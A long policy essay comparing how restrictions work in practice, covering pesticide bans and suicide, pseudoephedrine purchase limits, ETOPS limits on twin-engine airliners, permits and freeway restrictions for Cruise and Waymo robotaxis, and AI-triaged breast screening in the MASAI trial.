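Children swallow magnets mostly by accident. A restriction may work differently when someone intends to harm themselves or others, because they might look for another means. Pesticides are an important test of this, since they account for more than 100,000 suicides a year worldwide, many in farming communities in Asia.

*Prevention of suicide with regulations aimed at restricting access to highly hazardous pesticides* (Gunnell, Knipe and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 27 studies from 16 countries. Some countries had banned particular pesticides, while others had limited their sale, for example to people who needed them for work.

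| | National bans | Sales limits |
|---|---|---|
| Countries studied | 6 | 5 |
| Countries where pesticide suicides then fell | 5 | 3 |

Overall suicide rates also fell in three of the countries with bans. This suggests that many people who would have died did not turn to another method, although other changes in those countries may have contributed. The best sign that sales limits had an overall benefit came from Denmark, but suicides by other methods fell there too, so the limits may not have been responsible.

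The gap between five out of six and three out of five is small and could easily be due to chance. The case for bans rests more on study quality. The reviewers judged that only five of the 27 studies used the best analytical methods, and four of those supported bans. They found no high-quality studies of limiting sales to occupational users.

Bans are also easier to study than sales limits. A ban usually has a known start date and covers specific products across a whole country, so researchers can test whether deaths departed from their earlier trend and whether only deaths involving the banned products changed. Sales limits may take effect gradually, and enforcement may vary from shop to shop. If deaths don't fall, researchers often can't tell whether the rule failed or sellers ignored it.

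Bans can also be expected to work better because sellers cannot foresee who might use a pesticide in a crisis. A farmer who buys one for a crop passes any check on occupation, then keeps it on the farm, where others in the household may be able to reach it. A ban stops everyone from buying the most dangerous products, and removes them from homes as old stocks run out.

The main drawback of a ban would be lower harvests. Manuweera and colleagues (2008) found no drop in yields after Sri Lanka's main pesticide bans. Farmers could turn to less toxic products or other ways of controlling pests. The government took a few products off the market but left other pesticides on sale, much as the magnet rule still allows weaker magnets.

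### Cold medicine: limits that buyers could share

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but it can also be made into methamphetamine. In the early 2000s, many small illegal laboratories in the United States made methamphetamine from cold tablets. A ban would have taken an effective medicine from millions of people, so lawmakers limited how much each person could buy.

Under federal rules that took full effect in September 2006, shops must keep the tablets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Buyers must show photo identification and sign a logbook, and they may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. That is enough for ordinary treatment, since an adult taking the maximum daily dose of 240 milligrams uses 7.2 grams in 30 days. A laboratory needs far more than one household, so the limits were supposed to make its purchases slow and conspicuous.

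Methamphetamine makers got round the limits by recruiting more buyers. These straw purchasers, or "smurfs", each showed genuine identification and bought a legal amount, so ten people could collect up to 90 grams in 30 days. Paper logbooks made the limits even easier to evade, because one shop could not see what a customer had bought at another. Many states then introduced electronic systems that linked shops and blocked purchases above the limit. GAO's *State Approaches Taken to Control Access to Key Methamphetamine Ingredient* (2013) found that these systems helped enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of laboratories, largely because of smurfing.

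Oregon went further and required a prescription from July 2006. A doctor could judge whether a patient needed the drug, which a shop assistant could not, and each member of a group of smurfs would need a separate prescription. GAO reported that laboratory incidents in Oregon fell by more than 90% from their 2004 peak. In a statistical analysis that also covered Mississippi's later prescription rule, GAO found a strong association between prescription rules and fewer incidents.

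The prescription rule probably explains only part of Oregon's decline. The state had already moved the tablets behind the counter and required identification, and incidents fell steeply before July 2006. They also fell sharply in other western states that never required a prescription.

Having fewer laboratories did not necessarily reduce the supply of methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examines what happened after the federal government shut down two large suppliers of the drug's ingredients in 1995. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by about half, and admissions for treatment by 35%. But the price returned to its earlier level within four months, and the other measures had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially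 at any point.

This targeted wholesale supply, so it does not directly test purchase limits in shops, but it shows how quickly an illegal market can adapt even to a severe shortage. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) later estimated that state limits on over-the-counter sales had reduced the number of laboratories by 36%, but they found no clear drop in use of the drug.

Large producers in Mexico supplied much of the American methamphetamine market. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, they switched to methods that did not need it, and cold tablets became largely irrelevant to the supply. The American restrictions still had some value because home laboratories cause fires and burns and contaminate houses, but removing the laboratories from a neighbourhood did not necessarily reduce the amount of methamphetamine there.

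The restrictions burdened ordinary buyers. Federal limits meant they had to find an open pharmacy counter and show identification, and Oregon also required a prescription, which could mean paying for an appointment. GAO could not establish how much this had affected consumers, though it found limited effects on the health-care system. Many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which people could buy without going to the counter. In 2023 the FDA's advisers unanimously concluded that phenylephrine does not relieve congestion when swallowed at the usual dose, and in November 2024 the agency proposed removing it from products taken by mouth.

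Oregon dropped its prescription requirement for pseudoephedrine on January 1, 2022. Adults can again buy it from a pharmacist, who checks their identification and records the sale electronically.

### When a check at the counter works

A check at the counter can work only if the seller can verify the fact that determines the danger, as pharmacists could with clozapine. A cashier can confirm that the buyer of a magnet set is an adult, but not whether a young child will later find a loose magnet at home. With cold tablets, the danger depends on the buyer's purpose, and a valid driving licence doesn't show whether someone is buying for a methamphetamine maker. Oregon's prescription rule came closer to checking purpose because a doctor can ask about symptoms, but a patient can still lie about them.

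The product also has to stay with the person who passed the check. Natalizumab meets this condition almost perfectly because a nurse infuses it into the patient's vein. Lawn darts, magnets and pesticides stay in a home for years, within reach of people the seller never met, and a buyer can pass cold tablets on within minutes. Changing such products protects people a check on the buyer would miss, which is why the agency that regulates magnets limited their strength.

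Even a well-designed check achieves little if people who want to misuse a product can easily get a substitute. When local methamphetamine laboratories closed, users could buy imported supplies. Limits on powerful magnets don't face this problem, because toddlers don't seek out another source. Suicidal people could also switch methods, but overall suicide fell after some pesticide bans, which suggests that many did not.

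Legitimate buyers need a good substitute that is easy to get. Families had other garden games, and Sri Lankan farmers had other ways to protect their crops, so the bans on lawn darts and pesticides did them little harm. People with blocked noses were offered phenylephrine, a poor substitute, so the case for keeping pseudoephedrine on sale, with some restrictions, is much stronger than the case for keeping lawn darts.

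## Twin-engine airliners: routes extended as engines proved reliable

Airlines record every engine that stops in flight, and aviation regulators used such records to relax a restriction on twin-engine airliners in steps. US airlines could once fly these planes only on routes that stayed within 60 minutes of an airport. The limit later rose to 120 minutes, then 180, and now exceeds five hours for some models. The scheme for flying beyond 60 minutes is called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

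### The 60-minute rule

US regulators adopted the rule in 1953, when piston engines failed about once every 4,000 hours, according to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a history of ETOPS. The 60-minute limit applied over land as well as sea and was based on the speed an aircraft could maintain with one engine dead. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempted airliners with three engines.

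The 60-minute rule had little effect on twin-engine airliners until they had the range to cross an ocean. The Boeing 767, which entered service in 1982, could fly 190 passengers from St. Louis to Paris for about $30,000, while a four-engine Boeing 747 with 370 seats cost $56,000. The cost per seat was similar, but an airline flying the 767 had half as many seats to fill, so it could serve less busy routes. Under the rule, however, a 767 had to detour to stay near airports.

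TWA flew the first passenger service under the new scheme on February 1, 1985, from Boston to Paris, with a limit of 75 minutes. Eleven FAA officials on board watched the engine readings. The 767 still took 20 to 30 minutes longer than on a direct route, but it burned 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the three-engine aircraft that usually made the trip.

### What manufacturers and airlines had to show

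The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) turned two decades of guidance into binding rules and describes how the limit grew. The thresholds in the last column match the FAA's current design standard, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*.

| Maximum flying time to an airport on one engine | First allowed | Maximum engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1953 | None set |
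| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | None set |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 (from 1988) |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| 207 minutes | 2000, in the North Pacific | 0.02 |
| Longer, in certain regions | 2007 | 0.01 |

Each threshold applies to the 12-month average for all the world's aircraft with the same airframe and engine combination, including those on short routes. The FAA could therefore collect evidence about long flights while it still prohibited them, because running an engine 20 minutes from an airport provides much the same evidence of its reliability as running it three hours away. Few of the drug restrictions produced such useful evidence about the uses they ruled out.

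The FAA first allowed 120 minutes without these numbers. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), the original guidance, required the chance of both engines failing independently to be at most 1 in 100 million per hour, but set no shutdown rate. Officials reviewed every engine problem and required a remedy for each. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, reports that airlines objected to continual upgrades in which they had no say. Once the agency set a numerical standard in December 1988, it could monitor approved aircraft without demanding a change after every new fault. Manufacturers also knew in advance what they had to achieve to get a longer limit.

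Engine reliability was never enough by itself. The 1985 guidance also covered the rest of the aircraft and the airline:

- The engine and airframe normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service together before the FAA assessed them.
- The aircraft needed at least three independent sources of electrical power, and its cargo fire protection had to outlast the longest diversion, with 15 minutes to spare for holding.
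- The airline needed 12 months' experience with the aircraft. Its mechanics had to monitor engine condition and oil consumption, and could not release an aircraft for a long flight after an engine shutdown until they had dealt with the cause.
- Crews trained for diversions and carried enough fuel to cope with an engine failure and a loss of cabin pressure at the worst point of the route. Airlines also had to check that the weather at the diversion airports would allow a landing.
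- The airline had to make a test flight with FAA observers and show that its crew could handle the loss of an engine and of engine-generated electricity, unless it had already done so in a simulator.

To move up to 180 minutes, an airline normally needed another 12 months of experience at 120. To meet the first standard, a manufacturer whose engine met the 0.05 threshold but not 0.02 also had to list the changes that would bring it down to 0.02.

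The FAA mostly ties permission for diversion times beyond 180 minutes to particular regions. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains that longer diversions may add risk, so airlines should still plan to stay within 180 minutes where they can.

### The chance of losing both engines

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, an engine stops once in 50,000 hours on average. Two engines on a 10-hour flight run for 20 engine-hours, so the chance of a first shutdown is about 20 in 50,000, or 4 in 10,000. If the nearest airport is three hours away, the chance that the other engine then stops during the diversion is 3 in 50,000, or 6 in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is:

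0.0004 × 0.00006 = 0.000000024

That is 2.4 in 100 million, or about one flight in 42 million. The calculation overstates the danger by assuming that the first engine always stops at the farthest point from an airport. It also understates the danger somewhat, because the remaining engine has to work harder.

The same method gives the following results for the other thresholds, with 5.5 hours as an example of a very long diversion.

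| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Length of diversion | Chance of both engines failing on a 10-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 10 in 100 million |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 2.4 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 5.5 hours | 1.1 in 100 million |

The first row gives a risk of 1 in 100 million per hour of flight, the maximum in the 1985 guidance. The lower rows allow longer diversions at less risk because the calculation multiplies by the shutdown rate twice, once for each engine, so halving the rate cuts the risk to a quarter.

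The FAA's 2003 proposal used this relationship in an index that multiplied the length of the route by the average distance to a diversion airport and by the square of the shutdown rate. If the rate fell from 0.02 to 0.01, the average distance could be four times as long without changing the index. The agency concluded that at rates below 0.01, other equipment, such as fire suppression, should determine how far an aircraft could go. European regulators preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for three-hour diversions to 0.01 for ten-hour ones. The FAA kept a single figure to avoid reassessing the engines every time a manufacturer asked for a longer limit.

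### Causes that stop both engines

Multiplying the two engines' chances of failure is valid only if the failures are independent. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with about half the fuel it needed because of a unit conversion mistake. Both engines stopped, and the captain glided to a landing at a former air base. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost its fuel through a leak and landed in the Azores with neither engine running.

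Extra engines do not protect against such causes. The FAA also lists a three-engine airliner that nearly lost all its engines after mechanics installed a part incorrectly on each, and a four-engine 747 that flew into volcanic ash over Alaska. The first failure can also cause the second, for example if a worn engine breaks down under the extra load.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shared cause stops both engines on one flight in a million. That would be about 40 times the risk calculated for independent failures at 0.02, and making each engine more reliable would barely reduce the total. Remedies therefore have to target causes that can affect both engines. Airlines avoid having the same mechanic work on both engines during one maintenance visit, so that one person cannot repeat a mistake. New designs need a low-fuel alert that gives the crew enough time to reach a diversion airport.

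Maintenance mistakes were a problem from the start. In three early cases, oil shortages caused by poor maintenance forced crews to shut down an engine, and one FAA official admitted being "a little surprised" by how often engine problems occurred in the first six months. DeSantis counts 25 reported events in the first 13,000 ETOPS flights, up to December 1986, including six that happened more than 60 minutes from an airport.

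### The Boeing 777: approval from the first day

Under the original scheme, airlines had to fly a new aircraft on shorter routes for a year or more before they could use it on the routes they had bought it for. Boeing wanted the 777, which entered service in 1995, to have 180-minute approval on delivery. The FAA agreed to accept more testing in place of that service record, a method it called "early ETOPS".

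Tests cannot measure a shutdown rate as low as 0.02. A single engine would have to run nonstop for almost six years to reach 50,000 hours, the average time between shutdowns at that rate. Even the usual 250,000 hours would be expected to include only five shutdowns. So the manufacturer has to look for the causes of failure instead. Under the current version of the method, in the FAA's design standard, it must:

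1. Show that it has corrected relevant faults found in its earlier models.
2. Run the complete engine installation on a test stand, then take it apart and inspect it.
3. Put the small auxiliary engine that supplies backup power, if the design relies on one, through the equivalent of 3,000 flights.
4. Fly the aircraft on simulated long routes, including diversions of the maximum length on one engine, and after repeated exposure to humid weather on the ground.
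5. Report each problem to the FAA and resolve it.

Faults in the test flights must be no more frequent or serious than the FAA would expect from already approved aircraft. A manufacturer may also combine 15,000 engine-hours of service with most of these tests. Problem reporting continues after the aircraft enters service, because some faults appear only with use.

European regulators were less willing to rely on tests. They limited their own airlines' 777s to 120 minutes for the first year, according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever* reports later approvals of up to 330 minutes for the 777 in 2011 and 370 minutes for the Airbus A350 in 2014.

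### Objections and the safety record

Lynn Helms, who headed the FAA in the early 1980s, told Boeing it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine airliners fly long routes over water. His main worry was whether one engine could supply enough power for the controls, electronics and de-icing. Boeing added another source of electrical power and better fire suppression to the 767, and Helms reportedly changed his mind before he left office in January 1984.

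A representative of British airline pilots argued that ETOPS amounted to allowing single-engine passenger flights over water. McDonnell Douglas, a manufacturer with no long-range twin to sell at the time, called ETOPS a "totally new risk". In 1990 *Continuing the Etops Debate* repeated the safety analyst Robert Besco's objection that the failure of a single system should not put an aircraft into an emergency. According to AVweb's *ETOPS Mania*, supporters replied that twins are less likely to need to divert because they have fewer engines to fail. That is true of diversions caused by engine trouble, but each engine failure matters more on a twin. The FAA calculated in 2003 that a four-engine aircraft could have ten times the shutdown rate of a twin and still run the same risk of a critical loss of power. Some pilots worked with the regulator, including through ALPA, a US pilots' union that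 helped develop the guidance of both 1985 and 1988.

ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, engine shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or less, at most half the rate the FAA had once considered the best possible. The agency credits better designs and the maintenance that ETOPS required. Engines would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but manufacturers had a strong reason to fix faults because the routes their customers could fly depended on the shutdown rate.

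The longest diversions have also been tested in practice. In March 2003 a United Airlines 777 from Auckland to Los Angeles lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii.

DeSantis found that by 2013, after millions of flights, no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger that the scheme was meant to address. That finding excludes several twin-engine crashes, including those of an Air France A330 lost over the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors failed and the pilots made errors, and a British Airways 777 that came down just short of a London runway in 2008 because ice had clogged its fuel system. DeSantis excludes the 777 crash because it happened during landing. That is reasonable for judging the distance limits, but blocked fuel is the sort of shared cause that the engine calculation leaves out.

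The absence of such losses is only weak evidence that the calculation is right. At 2.4 double failures per 100 million flights, ten million flights would produce an average of only 0.24. Single shutdowns are common enough to count, so they are a more useful basis than crashes for extending the limit.

### When engines fall below the standard

When an engine type exceeds its shutdown limit, the engine and aircraft manufacturers must tell airlines how to bring the rate back down, and the FAA reviews their plans. The engine type does not automatically lose its approval, but if the FAA finds the aircraft unsafe, it can order repairs or withdraw the ETOPS approval. Aircraft approved through early ETOPS have no binding limit on their worldwide shutdown rate until they accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, because one or two early shutdowns could push the rate far too high.

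Individual airlines face the same statistical problem. In the FAA's example, an airline has ten twins that each fly ten hours a day, for a total of 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown would raise its rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and keep it above the 0.01 limit for the next 12 months. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and remain below the limit. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. The airline must investigate every shutdown, and if several have a common cause or indicate a wider fault in its ETOPS programme, the FAA can shorten its diversion limit or withdraw permission until the airline fixes the problem.

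The FAA can also shorten the limit for a whole engine type. In April 2018 it cut the limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140. Some of these engines had cracked compressor blades. If one engine stopped, the high power needed from the other during a long diversion could have made it fail too.

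## Driverless cars: limits on where and when they may drive

A driverless car has to deal with whatever it meets on the street, so companies and regulators decide in advance the conditions in which it may drive itself. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. They can limit the car to certain districts, types of road, speeds, weather and hours. When Cruise, controlled by General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, its cars could carry paying passengers only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog.

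Limits on where and when a driverless car may drive are scope restrictions, and software can do much of the enforcement. California's rules require a company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside those limits. A map can keep a car out of a district more reliably than a signed form can keep a drug from the wrong patient. But the map may not show a lane that workers closed an hour ago, so the car has to recognize the cones itself.

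### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. A company must get three permits in order, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* details the rules for the last permit and for later changes to the domain. The figures below are for ordinary cars; heavy trucks need ten times the mileage.

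| Stage | What the company may do | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test with a trained person at the wheel | Insurance and trained test drivers |
| Driverless testing | Test with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 test miles with a driver |
| Deployment | Offer the cars for public use | 50,000 driverless test miles in the intended domain, and a safety case |
| Wider domain | Add areas, road types or hours | 25,000 test miles in the new domain, an updated safety case and DMV approval |

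A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe. A company also needs approval to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour or to remove a weather limit. To carry paying passengers, it needs a separate permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The mileage requirements are too low to show that a car is safe. Human drivers in the cities where robotaxis operate have roughly three or four injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would average 0.15 to 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car several times as dangerous as a human driver could easily finish the test without hurting anybody. Approval therefore depends mainly on the safety case and on the DMV's judgement that the car poses no "unreasonable risk".

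The DMV can also narrow a permit after granting it. It may reduce the number of cars, the hours or the domain, or require a person in each vehicle. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

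### Remote staff

Robotaxi companies employ people to monitor the cars remotely. A remote driver can steer a car, whereas a remote assistant only advises it. When a Waymo car needs help, for example because a lorry blocks the street, it sends camera images and a question to an assistant. The assistant may answer or suggest a path, but the car still drives itself and can reject the suggestion.

California requires driverless cars to have a communication link that makes human escalation possible. Company staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

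A remote assistant can't help with a problem that the car doesn't detect. In several of Waymo's freeway incidents, the software did not recognize the construction zone, so nothing triggered a request for help. A person's involvement does not guarantee a good outcome either. SFist (2026), a local news site, reported that in May 2026 a passenger posted a video of a frightening freeway ride, with sirens audible, and a second video showing that a remote operator had taken over the car beforehand.

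### Cruise: a suspended permit and a closed business

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with serious injuries.

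Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the whole video but had internet trouble, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, also left out the dragging.

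On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing the danger and the misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. It returned to some cities with people at the wheel, but in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was probably not the only cause.

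Halving the fleet in August had reduced the chance of a collision, but the fault that worsened the pedestrian's injuries could have appeared on almost any street at any hour, so limits on where and when the cars drove would not have prevented it. The DMV also had less reason to trust a narrower permit, because much of its evidence about the cars' safety comes from the company.

### Waymo: freeways opened and closed again

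Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded city by city. It opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, then added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. It first offered passengers freeway trips in November 2025, after years of testing. A year later, freeways were open in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter counts 15 operating areas.

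Problems with closed lanes began in the spring of 2026. The first rows below come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later rows come from news reports of a second filing and of the DMV's order.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
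| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, updates the software from June 16 and starts to return on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updates the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from freeways on November 11 |

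The June update was supposed to help cars recognize construction zones, slow down in them and give them priority over other freeway hazards. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It gradually restored freeway rides for passengers from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By October, cars were entering closed lanes again.

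The DMV's order cites three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, which Sataua dates to November 5. According to Waymo's filing, three cars entered closed lanes on November 9, so either one date is wrong or there were two such incidents. The order also cites a car that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

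The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the order became public only on November 17. Despite that headline, the order applied only to California, and Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets. It continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel, and its city service stayed open.

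On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can usually fix with a software update. One recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed that fix on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy as of November 30, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until there is one.

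### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculated that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers have published the method in earlier papers, and it works roughly like this:

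1. Count the crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and injured somebody, whoever was at fault. Companies must report these to NHTSA.
2. Take the crashes that police recorded in the same counties, keep those involving ordinary passenger vehicles on similar roads, and divide by the miles people drove there.
3. Raise the human rate to allow for crashes that never reached the police. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported.
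4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

If the human rate were four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had 1,080 injury crashes over 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194. If Waymo used the 32% estimate for the whole benchmark, leaving out the third step would cut the reduction from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. Some correction is reasonable because robotaxi companies have to report crashes that two private drivers might settle between themselves.

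A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of police data. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so only about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's whole record.

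Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its cars and software make it hard to draw firm conclusions. Many of the miles come from versions that no longer exist. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive person would be harder to beat.

Even a perfect average over the permitted roads would reveal little about other roads. Short flights gave the FAA useful evidence about how engines would perform on long ones, but driving on city streets provides almost no evidence about how a car will handle cones on a freeway at night. If 10 million of the 270 million miles were on freeways, and the cars crashed there at twice the human rate but 82% less often than humans elsewhere, they would still have about 75% fewer crashes overall, assuming the human rate was the same on both kinds of road.

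The construction-zone incidents wouldn't affect the average, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall. If a car drives at speed towards road workers and everybody gets out of the way, the trip counts the same as a safe one.

### How well the freeway restriction worked

Waymo kept most of its service. It still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and eight of its 13 areas already had no freeway service. The exact loss can't be calculated without knowing what share of trips used freeways. Passengers on long journeys, such as to an airport, must now take a slower ride or another car. Some will travel with human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and a robotaxi that avoids the freeway passes more junctions and pedestrians.

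The restriction was also easy to enforce because Waymo owns all its cars and can change where they drive through software. The makers of lawn darts, by contrast, had no control over the sets people already owned. Waymo had used the same approach earlier in the year, after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA noted in its reply to that recall that Waymo had tightened the weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

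Some faults are hard to contain with a convenient limit on where or when cars may drive. Federal investigators are looking into Waymos that passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights on city streets, which remained open to the cars. Most of these incidents happened after the company had installed a software fix. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children travelled to and from school, but the company refused and relied on software updates instead. Waymo would have lost rides at busy times by limiting its hours, but the limit would have protected children while engineers found out whether the updates worked.

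The reasons for restricting freeway driving changed over the year. In April, Waymo's safety committee acted on incidents in the company's records and began its review the day after the second group of incidents. In May, the committee again met within a day, though the passenger's video soon made the problem public. In November, Waymo had already recorded eight incidents and changed the software, but its cars were still using freeways when three more entered closed lanes. Waymo stopped freeway driving only after the regulator intervened, and a video of the car trying to pass the police had spread widely by the time the order became public.

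The DMV's response was much narrower than its suspension of Cruise. Under its rules, the DMV could have suspended every car with an open recall of its driving software, which after November 19 meant Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Keeping the city service open was reasonable because the hazard was specific to freeways and regulators had not accused Waymo of hiding it.

It is less clear what should count as proof that the cars can return. In May Waymo said its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 11 entries between October 1 and November 9 would be about one for every 36,000 zones. But the daily figure includes city streets, and the risk depends on how many times the cars met closed freeway lanes, which may have been far fewer.

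The rules set no maximum rate for entering closed lanes, whereas airliners have limits on the rate of engine shutdowns. To show with 95% confidence that a car would enter fewer than one in 10,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a single entry. It could collect some of these safely with specialists at the wheel and add more in simulation, but a few weeks of freeway driving without an incident would not be enough. The cars had been back on freeways for about three months before the first of the October incidents.

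## AI in breast screening and prescription renewal: sending riskier cases to a doctor

Medical software can pass difficult cases to a doctor, just as a driverless car that gets stuck can call on a remote assistant. This lets an organization automate part of a job without trusting the software with all of it. A large Swedish trial used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Utah is going further by testing an AI system that would eventually renew most prescriptions without a doctor's review.

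### How escalation works

Most escalation systems follow the same steps:

1. The software examines a case and scores it, for example for the risk of cancer, or checks it for warning signs.
2. A threshold decides what happens next. Cases above it go to a person, and the rest go ahead automatically or with less review.
3. The person accepts, changes or rejects the software's decision.
4. Developers may use the person's decision to retrain the software or move the threshold.

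The reviewers' workload is the number of cases × the share escalated × the minutes per review. Suppose a service receives 20,000 requests a month and escalates 10% of them, and its doctors spend three minutes on each. They need 100 hours a month. If the developers make the software more cautious and it escalates 20%, the doctors need 200 hours. If the company doesn't hire anyone, the doctors have only 90 seconds for each case.

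Reviewers give feedback only on the cases they see. When the software wrongly clears a case, nobody corrects it unless the mistake causes visible harm. Checking a random sample of cleared cases helps, but a small sample can miss rare mistakes. If the software wrongly clears 10 cases out of 10,000, a 5% sample will include, on average, only 0.5 of those 10 cases.

### The MASAI trial

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI (HealthDay, 2026). In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read (*AI software as a third reader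 in breast cancer screening*).

A radiologist read every scan, and the AI decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 1,000 women, that means roughly 1,100 readings (900 single readings, plus two each for the other 100 women) instead of the 2,000 needed for double reading. This 45% cut is close to the 44.2% that the trial measured.

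| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
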